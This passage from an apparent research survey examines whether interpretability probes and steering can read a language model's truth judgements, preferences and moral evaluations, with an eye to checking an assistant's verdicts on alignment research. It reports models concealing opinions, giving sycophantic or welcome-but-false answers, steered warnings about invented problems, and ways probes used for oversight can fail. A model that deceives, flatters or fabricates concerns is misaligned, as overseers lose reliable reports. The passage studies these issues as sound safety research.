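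Lu and colleagues used the same method to find two more directions, one from asking the model whether words such as "gain" and "loss" are positive or negative, and one from claims about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b". When they scored the word activations along both the opinion direction and the word direction, the scores had a correlation of 0.964. For the alphabet, the correlation was 0.995. They named the common direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it covers how good something is (valence) and whether the model agrees with a claim (assent).

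These near-perfect correlations overstate how similar the directions are. Compared number by number, the directions correlated at only 0.56 and 0.64. Quite different directions can rank the same activations almost identically, as in Ying and colleagues' comparison of probes. So although the opinion direction works on simple facts, the model could still have partly separate representations of what is good and what is true.

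Steering gives better evidence that the direction affects both kinds of judgement. Adding the direction changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". On factual questions, it changed the model's reasoning as well as its answer. On a question about toads and frogs, the model listed differences between them when steered towards "no" and cited their biological classification when steered towards "yes".

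Steering also affected open-ended arguments. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to evaluate 30 statements about social issues, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, steering moved both its reasoning and its conclusion towards support or opposition. Another language model still rated 66.7% of the arguments as sound at the strongest setting towards opposition, compared with 36.7% at the strongest setting towards support. If research reviews work the same way, an assistant could write a reasonable-looking case for a verdict that its reasoning did not produce.

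Lu and colleagues repeated the work on eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and checked whether activation scores in the alphabet task predicted the model's own answers or the correct ones.

| Model | AUROC for the model's own answers | AUROC for the right answers | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
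| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In the three smaller models, the scores fit the model's own answers better than they fit the truth, as Lu's later experiments would suggest. In the largest model, they fit the truth better, separating true from false claims almost perfectly even though the model answered more than a fifth of the questions wrongly. One model tested on 100 questions about the alphabet cannot establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that Lu's findings on models of up to 14 billion parameters hold for much larger ones.

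### Without an answer key

Nobody can say which row of Lu's table "this alignment approach is promising" belongs in. Without the rows, the four cells reduce to two, endorsed and rejected, and researchers can compute only the difference between their averages. They cannot run the conflict test, because cells B and C require claims that someone knows to be right or wrong. The data look the same whether such claims are right or wrong but nobody knows which, as on a realist view, or are neither, as on some expressivist views.

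That leaves the model's verdict as the natural target. It is available for any claim the model can answer with yes or no, and it is the variable that transferred between domains in Lu's experiments. This is an inference, since Lu tested no evaluative claims, but researchers could check part of it by fitting the self-judgement direction on maths and films, applying it to research claims before the model has judged them, and seeing whether it predicts the verdicts.

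A successful prediction would not rule out every other explanation. A model's verdict on a proposal probably correlates with its preference for that proposal, and a direction built from a model's preferences also separates true from false statements. Some judgements contain forecasts, such as that the honest-report method will halve deceptive answers by a given date. Once that date has passed, researchers could fill all four cells for those forecasts. They could also use expert agreement as the answer key, though "correct" would then mean "accepted by experts".

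### A defect or the right target?

For people who want a check on the proposal itself, a probe that tracks the assistant's verdict is a defect. Suppose that half of all proposals are promising and that the assistant judges 70% of them correctly, whether they are promising or not. When it writes "promising", it is right with a probability of 0.7. If a second reviewer is equally accurate, makes errors independently and also says "promising", the probability rises to

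0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

A probe that tracks the assistant's verdict will nearly always agree with it, so its agreement leaves the probability that the verdict is correct at 0.7. Anyone who treated the probe as a second reviewer would be overconfident in the verdict.

Training can also shift a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the merits of a case. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. After training, that word scored highest on their value direction in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When they told some of these models to use the word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards high value had the same effect. An assistant whose training rewarded a fashionable research term might likewise become more confident about any proposal containing it, and a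 probe of its verdict would register the increase.

People may also want to know whether the assistant means what it writes. For evaluating the process behind an output, as Carlsmith suggests, the assistant's opinion is the right target, even when it is mistaken. An interviewer who asks an economist about a policy wants her opinion and can judge the policy separately. A perfect truth probe would be a poor tool for this because, if the assistant sincerely but wrongly called a proposal promising, the probe would give the claim a low score and make an honest mistake look like a lie.

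Lu's labels for self-judgement are the model's own replies. If an assistant conceals its opinion of a proposal, it may also conceal it when asked for a yes or no, and a probe trained on such replies would learn to predict them instead of the opinion. Training on maths and films should reduce this risk, because a model has less reason to misreport its view of them. But the probe would then have to transfer to cases where the model does have a reason to misreport, and Ying and colleagues' probes failed on sycophantic answers, which is discouraging.

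If probes of this kind were shown to transfer to research claims, their scores could reasonably be labelled "how strongly the assistant endorses this approach". The label "probability that the approach is promising" would still be wrong without other evidence of how often the assistant's endorsements turn out well.

### Four criteria for belief

A model that endorses a claim once, when asked, does not necessarily believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for when it is useful to call something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees. They meant the criteria for factual claims, and the criteria apply differently to evaluative ones.

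Under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement, the beliefs that a probe decodes should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. They exclude "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from such tests because it is unsettled, and "this approach is promising" would be excluded for the same reason. They do not require accuracy on every topic, just as someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. A representation could therefore meet this requirement on claims about cities and arithmetic before anyone applied it to research claims, but people would need a separate reason to trust it on those.

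Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones but decided against it, partly because reasonableness is usually harder to test. For research claims, reasonableness may be easier to test than truth. If a proposal reports a fall from 20% to 5% in a trial, a researcher could change the 5% to 19% and check whether the score for "promising" drops, without needing to know whether the approach is promising.

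**Coherence** is the criterion that works best without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but someone who gives "even" a probability of 0.9 should give "odd" 0.1. Similarly, a probe's scores for "promising" and "not promising" should add up to about 1, and "both approaches are promising" should never score higher than "the first approach is promising". Existing probes might work on such combinations, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained only on simple statements transferred well to logical combinations of them in capable models.

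The test needs some care with evaluative words, because the standard must stay the same across sentences. If "promising" has borderline cases that are neither true nor false, the two scores might also add up to less than 1 even if the model makes no mistake.

Coherence alone is also too weak to identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that properties such as "most Westerners believe this" can satisfy it. A probe that tracked whether reviewers would approve a proposal could pass every test in the last two paragraphs.

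**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A probe for research judgements depends on this criterion most, because it would let people read a model's beliefs where they don't know the answer. Researchers can measure uniformity across factual subjects with answer keys, but when they extend the probe to evaluative claims, they can compare it only with the model's own verdicts.

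Lu's results are more encouraging for someone looking for a representation of belief than for someone who wants a truth probe. Beliefs can be false, so a representation of belief should match the model's judgement even when the model is wrong, as when it sincerely endorses a wrong answer in cell C. The self-judgement direction did this across maths, films and two other sets of questions. The correctness direction reversed between subjects, and Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that does so as a different method of decoding.

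**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In one of their examples, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If steering its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was using the belief. For facts, they expect truer beliefs to improve performance. Nobody can score performance this way on a contested proposal, but people can test whether steering changes choices that should depend on the verdict, such as how the assistant divides a budget between two projects. Lu and colleagues' steering of arguments about debatable statements is a partial test of this kind. The budget test would not distinguish a belief that a project is promising from a liking for the project, because either could lead the assistant to give it more money.

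In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (ACL 2026), Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four criteria with linear probes. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data gave directions consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard take the findings as support for the view that language models can have beliefs, at least on some philosophical accounts.

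Coherence was only moderate, and it is the criterion that people can test most directly on research claims. The uniformity result also depends on varied training data with known answers. To extend that result to judgments like "promising", researchers would need either agreed labels for such judgments or evidence that a direction trained only on facts still predicts the model's verdicts on them.

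## What the model prefers

Language models have preferences at least in the minimal sense that they reliably pick some kinds of task over others. A probe's score for "this alignment approach is promising" could track such a preference, even if the probe was trained on statements labeled "true" and "false".

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an evaluative representation, which they define as an internal representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. To pass their three tests, an evaluative representation should predict the model's choices, change when the model's evaluation of the same object changes, and alter the model's choices when researchers steer along it.

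### From choices to utilities

To train a preference probe, researchers need a number for each option, but a model's choices only compare options with each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, convert one into the other. They described two outcomes to a model, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which it preferred. They put each question in both orders, since the order can affect the answer, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. They then assumed that an outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If the variation is normally distributed,

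P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large values.

Suppose that an assistant chooses repeatedly between three research tasks, and that every variance is 0.5, so that the denominator is 1.

| First task | Second task | Share choosing the first | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design an experiment | Review a proposal | 69% | 0.5 |
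| Review a proposal | Repeat an old trial | 92% | 1.4 |
| Design an experiment | Repeat an old trial | 97% | 1.9 |

Only differences in utility matter, so the old trial can have a utility of 0, which puts the review at 1.4 and the experiment at 1.9. The last row is a test of whether utilities describe the choices at all. The other two rows imply a difference of 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 between the experiment and the old trial, so the assistant should pick the experiment 97% of the time. If it had usually picked the old trial instead, its preferences would have formed a cycle, and no three utilities would have fitted them.

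For the largest of the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed preference cycles. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone, and they were more accurate in larger models.

These models only stated a preference, whereas Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whatever they picked. They again found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, though part of that trend came from weaker models favouring options because of their position. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that forcing a choice between two options makes the answers sensitive to framing, so some fitted utilities may reflect the framing of the question more than any stable preference.

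### Predicting choices

Gilg and colleagues applied this method to tasks. They told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose one of two tasks and complete it, and fitted a utility to each task in a pool of 6,000. The pool included real user requests, competition maths, harmful requests and requests that set values against each other. They used 4,000 tasks to train a linear probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. The probe reads the activation at the end of a single task's prompt, before the model starts to answer, and outputs a utility instead of a probability.

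On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues left one of 14 topics out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

A probe could get such results by detecting a task's topic rather than the model's evaluation of it. If a model likes maths, for example, detecting maths problems can help predict its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the same utilities, using vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's content as numbers. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on the models' own activations, and the gap was wider on topics missing from the training data. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives figures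 on new topics of 0.35 for a smaller encoder and 0.82 for Gemma. Gemma reached 0.63 before any training as an assistant, so a good part of the signal comes from learning to predict text.

### Following changes in preference

A stronger way to rule out that the probe tracks only a task's descriptive content is to keep the task fixed and change what the model prefers. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", Gemma picked tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's scores for those tasks rose too. Across topics, the changes in score and in choice had a correlation of about 0.95. The probe also worked when preferences conflicted, as with a maths problem about cheese for a model told that it loves one and hates the other. In the most fine-grained test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved a subject instead of finding it dull. In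 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the score for the task on that subject rose the most out of 50 tasks.

They also gave Gemma an evil persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and wrote the start of each conversation so that the model had already complied. On average, the probe scored the harmful conversations 4.52 lower than the harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher for Kross. The text encoder's probe was given the same conversations, including the persona prompt, and still scored the harmful ones lower, by 3.23 for the assistant and 1.01 for Kross. The text encoder therefore cannot account for the reversal, which makes this result the best evidence that the direction is evaluative.

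The gap reversed only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the model's side of the conversation. In Qwen, and in both models when the probe read the end of the user's request, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

A probe trained on the default assistant also predicted the choices of six other personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker, and did better for each than assuming that the persona shared the assistant's utilities. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, and the assistant's probe predicted them at +0.243, which has the right sign but accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The earlier report had found −0.16 for the same character. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, transfer almost vanished, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05 in the two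 directions. Anyone who trained a preference probe on an assistant and then fine-tuned the assistant to review research would have to retest the probe.

### Steering choices

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's. Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time at the strongest negative setting and about 99% of the time at the strongest positive one. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering also made the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which counts against the idea that the direction only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

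Steering barely worked on Qwen. In a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, it moved the share by at most 6 percentage points at a strength that worked on Gemma, and by 5 to 17 points at much higher strengths. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so Gemma can evidently choose without the direction, even though the direction is enough to control its choices.

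Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had it write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and used the stories to build a direction for each emotion word. They also had the model choose between 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Activities that produced more activation along the "blissful" direction tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that produced more along "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons. These are stated preferences, because the model only named its choices and did not carry out the activities.

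### Why a preference probe separates true from false

Gilg and colleagues also tested their probe on 500 true and 500 false commonsense claims, which they either asked the model to say or inserted as its answer to a question. The probe separated the true claims from the false ones, although it had been trained only on choices between tasks. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, these differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

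Preference is therefore another target that ordinary true and false statements cannot separate from truth.

One explanation is that the model prefers saying true things. Developers train assistants to be accurate, so the probe scores a request to state a falsehood like any other unattractive task. If so, the scores should reverse for a persona that likes lying. They did on Gemma, where the effect size went from +1.9 to −1.84 after a prompt describing a compulsive liar. A probe of factual truth should not have reversed, because the facts were the same.

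The probe may instead have picked up whether the model agrees with a claim. Lu and colleagues found that what a model considers good and what it accepts as true share a direction, and a liar persona might reverse what the model treats as acceptable in its current role. Gilg and colleagues kept only claims that both models had judged correctly three times out of three. This left no cases in which correctness and the model's verdict conflict, so the claims could not be used to separate agreement from truth.

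The text encoder complicates both explanations. It never chose a task, yet its probe separated true from false claims about as well as the preference probe did, and the scores also reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie. The encoder's probe might be using how plausible a claim sounds, or the encoder may have learned many of the facts itself. The probe may also have learned something evaluative from its training labels, which were Gemma's utilities. In any of these cases, the separation of true from false is weaker evidence about the model's own evaluations than the reversal on harmful requests, which the encoder's probe did not reproduce.

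True statements that a model would rather not make could help decide between these explanations. Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome. With other features held equal, having such an answer lowered a question's Elo score by 310 points, so a question that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen about 14% of the time. Suppose the trial of the honest-report method had failed and Mara hoped it had worked. "The method had no effect" would be true but unwelcome, and "The method worked well" would be false but welcome. A probe that tracked factual truth should score the first statement higher, while one that tracked what the model would like to say might score the second higher. Running a truth probe on such pairs would show whether its scores also reflect a preference for good news.

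### A tedious but valuable replication

Preferring to do a task differs from judging that the task is worth doing. Suppose the assistant rates the value of two projects for Mara. It gives 9 out of 10 to repeating the honest-report trial with 10,000 questions, each checked by the same dull procedure, because the whole programme depends on the original result. It gives 5 to sketching a new theory of deception. When Mara lets the assistant pick its own work, it chooses the theory 80% of the time. With the variances used earlier, the theory's utility is 0.84 higher than the replication's. A probe trained on the choices would therefore rank the projects in the opposite order from one trained on the ratings.

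Such a case is realistic given the results of Wang and colleagues, who offered models a choice between a task and a version twice its size. When the task was tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, models picked the shorter version more often than they did for creative tasks with equally long outputs. This aversion was stronger in more capable models. The same models also preferred questions where they thought help could be worth more, by 204 Elo points. Both preferences would apply to the replication, in opposite directions, and a preference probe would measure only the net result.

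Models can also like work that nobody needs. When Wang and colleagues let models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. The researchers then wrote questions that called for essays like these. Nearly every model preferred those questions to every kind that real people had asked, often by hundreds of points. An assistant with this preference might favour conceptual alignment proposals over data collection for reasons unrelated to their merits, though nobody appears to have tested this.

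Gilg and colleagues' probe reads the end of a request and estimates how much the model favours the requested task. After "Review this proposal", it would therefore score the task of reviewing, not the proposal. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models disliked requests for product or service recommendations and requests for ethical judgements. A low score on a request for a verdict could therefore reflect a dislike of that kind of question.

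However, preferences and judgements are partly connected inside the model. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business documents in which a routine request hid an ethical problem, such as an executive's email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They steered the words describing the problem along a preference direction learned from task choices. Steering towards higher preference suppressed Gemma's warning about the problem. In matched documents without any problem, steering the corresponding words towards lower preference made it warn about invented problems 49% of the time. If the same happened in research reviews, an assistant that favoured a proposal might overlook its flaws.

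The earlier report offers a small sign that Gemma's choices and ratings are separate. Steering the words of a task changed how often Gemma chose it but had no noticeable effect on how Gemma rated it. Steering changed the ratings only when applied at the start of the reply or during it.

A direct test would use four kinds of research task: valuable and interesting, valuable and tedious, worthless and interesting, and worthless and tedious. Researchers could measure the model's choices and its ratings of value separately, then apply a probe to the valuable but tedious tasks and the worthless but interesting ones, where choices and ratings should conflict. This is Lu's method for separating correctness from self-judgement, with value replacing correctness and preference replacing self-judgement. The test needs no answer key for research, because both labels come from the model.

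### The model's preferences and people's preferences

A model can also represent what people prefer. For example, an assistant trained on human ratings can get better ratings by predicting what its raters would like. A probe trained on people's choices uses different labels from one trained on the model's choices, even if the activations come from the same model.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tests whether a small classifier can identify which of two replies a person picked in a conversation, using a model's activations. The model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe, but the third version, from November 2026, reports 64.7% and 61.5%. These are still better than picking the longer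 reply, which is right 52% to 53% of the time.

The neural network's score was inflated because Kirin had always tested it with the preferred reply first. With the order reversed, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. In about three quarters of pairs, it favoured whichever reply came first. Its output for a pair was in effect a content score plus a bonus for position that averaged 1.26. Suppose the content score for the preferred reply is −0.5, which is wrong. Adding 1.26 gives 0.76, and the test counts the pair as right. Kirin's remedy is to score each pair in both orders and take half the difference, which cancels the bonus:

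content score = (score with preferred reply first − score with preferred reply second) / 2

The first version checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94. But a constant bonus for one position would not change this correlation, so the check could not detect it.

The linear probe's 84.5% came from leakage between the training and test data. Kirin had turned each pair into two rows, the difference between the two activations and the same difference with its sign reversed, and then split the rows at random. Many test rows were therefore exact negatives of training rows. Reversing a row's sign also reverses the sign of a linear probe's score, so a probe that had fitted a training row would get its negative right without having learned anything general. A second probe, which judged replies one at a time, scored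 21.75%, far below chance, because a test reply often shared its conversation with a training reply that had the opposite label. The first version took this low score as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split removed both effects.

The second version overcorrected, and the linear probe scored 56.5%. This version cut long conversations off at 384 tokens, which removed the final replies, the only part that differs within a pair. About 8% of the test pairs were identical, either because of the cutoff or from the start, and each counted as an error.

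All three mistakes would be easy to make with research judgements. If a dataset always puts the reviewers' preferred proposal first, a classifier can learn the position. A proposal that reviewers compared with several others would appear in many pairs, so researchers would have to split the data by proposal as well as by pair. Cutting off long proposals could also remove the results section, which may be the main reason one proposal beat another.

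The corrected figures do not show that models represent their own preferences well and people's badly. In the earlier report on Gemma, the preference probe correctly predicted 77% of the model's choices between two tasks. But Gemma is about ten times the size of Ouro, and its utilities drew on roughly 15 comparisons per task, whereas Kirin's labels were single, noisy choices by individual people.

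Kirin also withdrew the claim that preference exists only as a comparison, because a linear probe cannot test it. For two replies with activations a and b,

w·(a − b) = w·a − w·b

so a probe that reads the difference is the same as one that scores each reply separately and subtracts. Kirin then compared a small network that read both replies together with one that scored them separately. The joint network was ahead by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which leaves the question open. "Promising" raises the same question, since it can mean worth pursuing at all or a better use of money than the alternatives. A linear probe trained on reviewers' comparisons would give every proposal a score of its own in either case, so the existence of such a score would not show which meaning the reviewers had in mind.

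## Moral, epistemic and other kinds of good in one representation

A research proposal can be well argued, well written, well meant and likely to work, but none of these merits guarantees the others. Someone who uses a probe to check a claim that a proposal is "promising" would want the probe's score to depend mainly on the argument and the chance of success. If the model represents all four merits in much the same way, good writing or good intentions could also raise the score.

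A model might use the same components to assess different kinds of merit without one assessment affecting another, just as one calculator can add up two bills without mixing them. Whether the assessments share components is therefore a separate question from whether one kind of merit distorts the assessment of another. Researchers have tested both.

### The same attention heads for every standard

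*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines whether models have separate machinery for moral judgement. Researchers can locate attention heads that affect how a model completes a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". But this prompt is about morality, calls for a judgement and contains the word "morally", and a head could be responding to any of these.

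Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs to separate the different kinds of good. The two short phrases in each pair differ by one to three tokens, and one is better than the other by a particular standard.

| Standard | Situation | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | A child is crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | A first camping trip is coming up | Inspecting the tent | Forgetting the tent |
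| Etiquette | A guest arrives at a party | Greeting the host | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetic | A historic mansion has hedges in front | Trimming the hedges | Hacking the hedges |
| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | A writer wants to cite a surprising statistic | Verifying it first | Trusting it |

The epistemic pairs come closest to judgements about research. Other pairs were descriptive, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after a drought. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four agreed with the intended reading. On a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs for the other four standards averaged 0.2.

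Liga and colleagues put each phrase in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Each prompt's score was the total probability the model gave to 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "justified", minus the total for 14 negative ones. They then ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one attention head's output with that head's output from the better phrase, and measured how much the score changed.

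They divided each head's effect by the total effect of all heads on the same pair. Suppose ten heads account for 0.06 of a total effect of 0.30 on a moral pair, and for 0.04 of 0.20 on an etiquette pair. Their raw effect is 50% larger on the moral pair, but their share is 20% on both. This correction matters because nearly every head had larger raw effects on moral pairs than on the original control pairs. In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was significant for 442 of 512 heads, so without the correction most heads would have seemed specialized for morality.

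The main test used ten heads per model, chosen beforehand using a different set of moral pairs. Across 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the ratio of these heads' share on moral pairs to their share on the other four standards was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The same heads therefore contribute about equally to verdicts on cruelty, bad manners and careless use of statistics.

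These heads also contribute to verdicts that involve no standard of conduct. In prompts without "morally", their share was the same for pairs such as winning and losing a raffle as for the four non-moral standards. Their share was about a fifth smaller for descriptive pairs about things, such as the harvest.

To test whether the models depend on these ten heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. With "morally" in the prompt, this removed 23% of the models' preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on the other standards, compared with about 1% for ten random heads. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions. Most of the preference remained, so it also depends on other parts of the models.

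The result is weaker for choices. When the models had to pick "Option A" or "Option B", removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for the other standards. An assistant may therefore use different components to choose between two proposals than to describe a single proposal as promising.

A single direction in the activations also affects all these verdicts. The researchers found it by subtracting the mean activation for the worse phrases in the non-moral pairs from the mean for the better ones. Steering with this direction made the verdicts of all 14 models more favourable on moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs. A probe trained on "promising" could easily pick up such a direction, because it would separate good proposals from bad ones whatever made them good.

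### What the models keep apart

The models can nevertheless identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five examples, then had them complete sentences of the form "[phrase] is a matter of". The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

Topic could explain part of this success, since moral pairs often mention victims and aesthetic ones mention gardens or murals. Another set of pairs controls for topic by changing only who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly a prudential one. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral version 90% of the time.

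Information about the standard has only a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% and affected other pairs less or not at all.

Some apparently moral representations depend on the word "morally". Liga and colleagues examined features found by sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few learned patterns. Features that had seemed to detect moral content were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones when both ended in "is morally". Without "morally", their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. A probe trained to separate research claims that end in "is promising" from neutral sentences might likewise detect mainly that word and little about the proposal. Using the same closing sentence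 for every proposal would prevent this.

Moral representations have some internal structure too. Two 2026 studies used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of these five concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In every model trained only to predict text, each direction helped identify Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern. The separation was sometimes slight, even at the direction's best layer, which is the one reported. Steering along a direction shifted answers to the matching questions on a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, but it also shifted answers about political ideology and general values.

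*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compares the directions of six probes, one for each of these concerns and one for liberty. In a small OLMo model, their average cosine similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common, which may be the emotional charge of moral statements rather than morality itself. The paper describes a control that would test this, using probes for positive and negative emotion in non-moral text, but reports that it was not run. The raffle pairs make this explanation more plausible because they show that some of the components involved in moral verdicts also respond to good and bad luck.

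### When one kind of value distorts another

Each of Liga and colleagues' pairs varies mainly by one standard, so the experiment does not show what happens when a phrase is good by one standard and bad by another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested such conflicts in *Value Entanglement*. They took 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and wrote each at four levels of grammatical error. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

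In the grammar set, one group of people rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.05, so a sentence's morality had little effect on how people judged its grammar, but it did affect many models' grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 for grammar to the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". It gave 9.29 to a sentence with a small grammatical error, about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water.

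The next table shows how strongly some models' ratings of grammar and price correlated with moral ratings, and how well their price ratings matched real prices.

| Model | Grammar with morality | Price with morality | Price with real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
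| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Morality had almost no effect on the grammar ratings of the last four models in the table, or on those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and the two GPT-OSS models. Cho and colleagues found the grammar effect largely in open-weight models, but the closed GPT-3.5 had the highest correlation of all the chat models, and the open Qwen3-32B, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS models had almost none. The number of parameters did not predict the effect either. Morality affected the price ratings of GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B but not their grammar ratings, so a model that separates one pair of values may still confuse another.

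Moral content distorted the models' ratings for grammar and price, but their moral ratings closely matched people's and hardly depended on grammar or price. Rarity may explain the grammar effect, because immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual in ordinary text. However, when the researchers matched sentences for how predictable they were to Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the model's grammar and morality ratings was still 0.40.

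The activations showed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues built difference-of-means directions for morality, grammar and price from separate examples. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the test sentences' scores along the morality and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. Grammar scores depended on both moral content and grammatical errors, while morality scores depended only on moral content. The correlation between price and morality scores was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. A price probe could therefore overvalue objects in morally good sentences at layer 9 and undervalue them at layer 17.

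To test whether the moral direction caused the distorted ratings, the researchers reversed it. If d is the moral direction with length 1, they replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − 2(d·h)d

For example, if d is (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (−3, 2). Applying this change in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. At the best layer, it raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. It did not affect ratings of unrelated properties such as the size of animals, but it made the model's moral ratings less accurate, lowering their correlation with people's ratings on a separate set of scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68.

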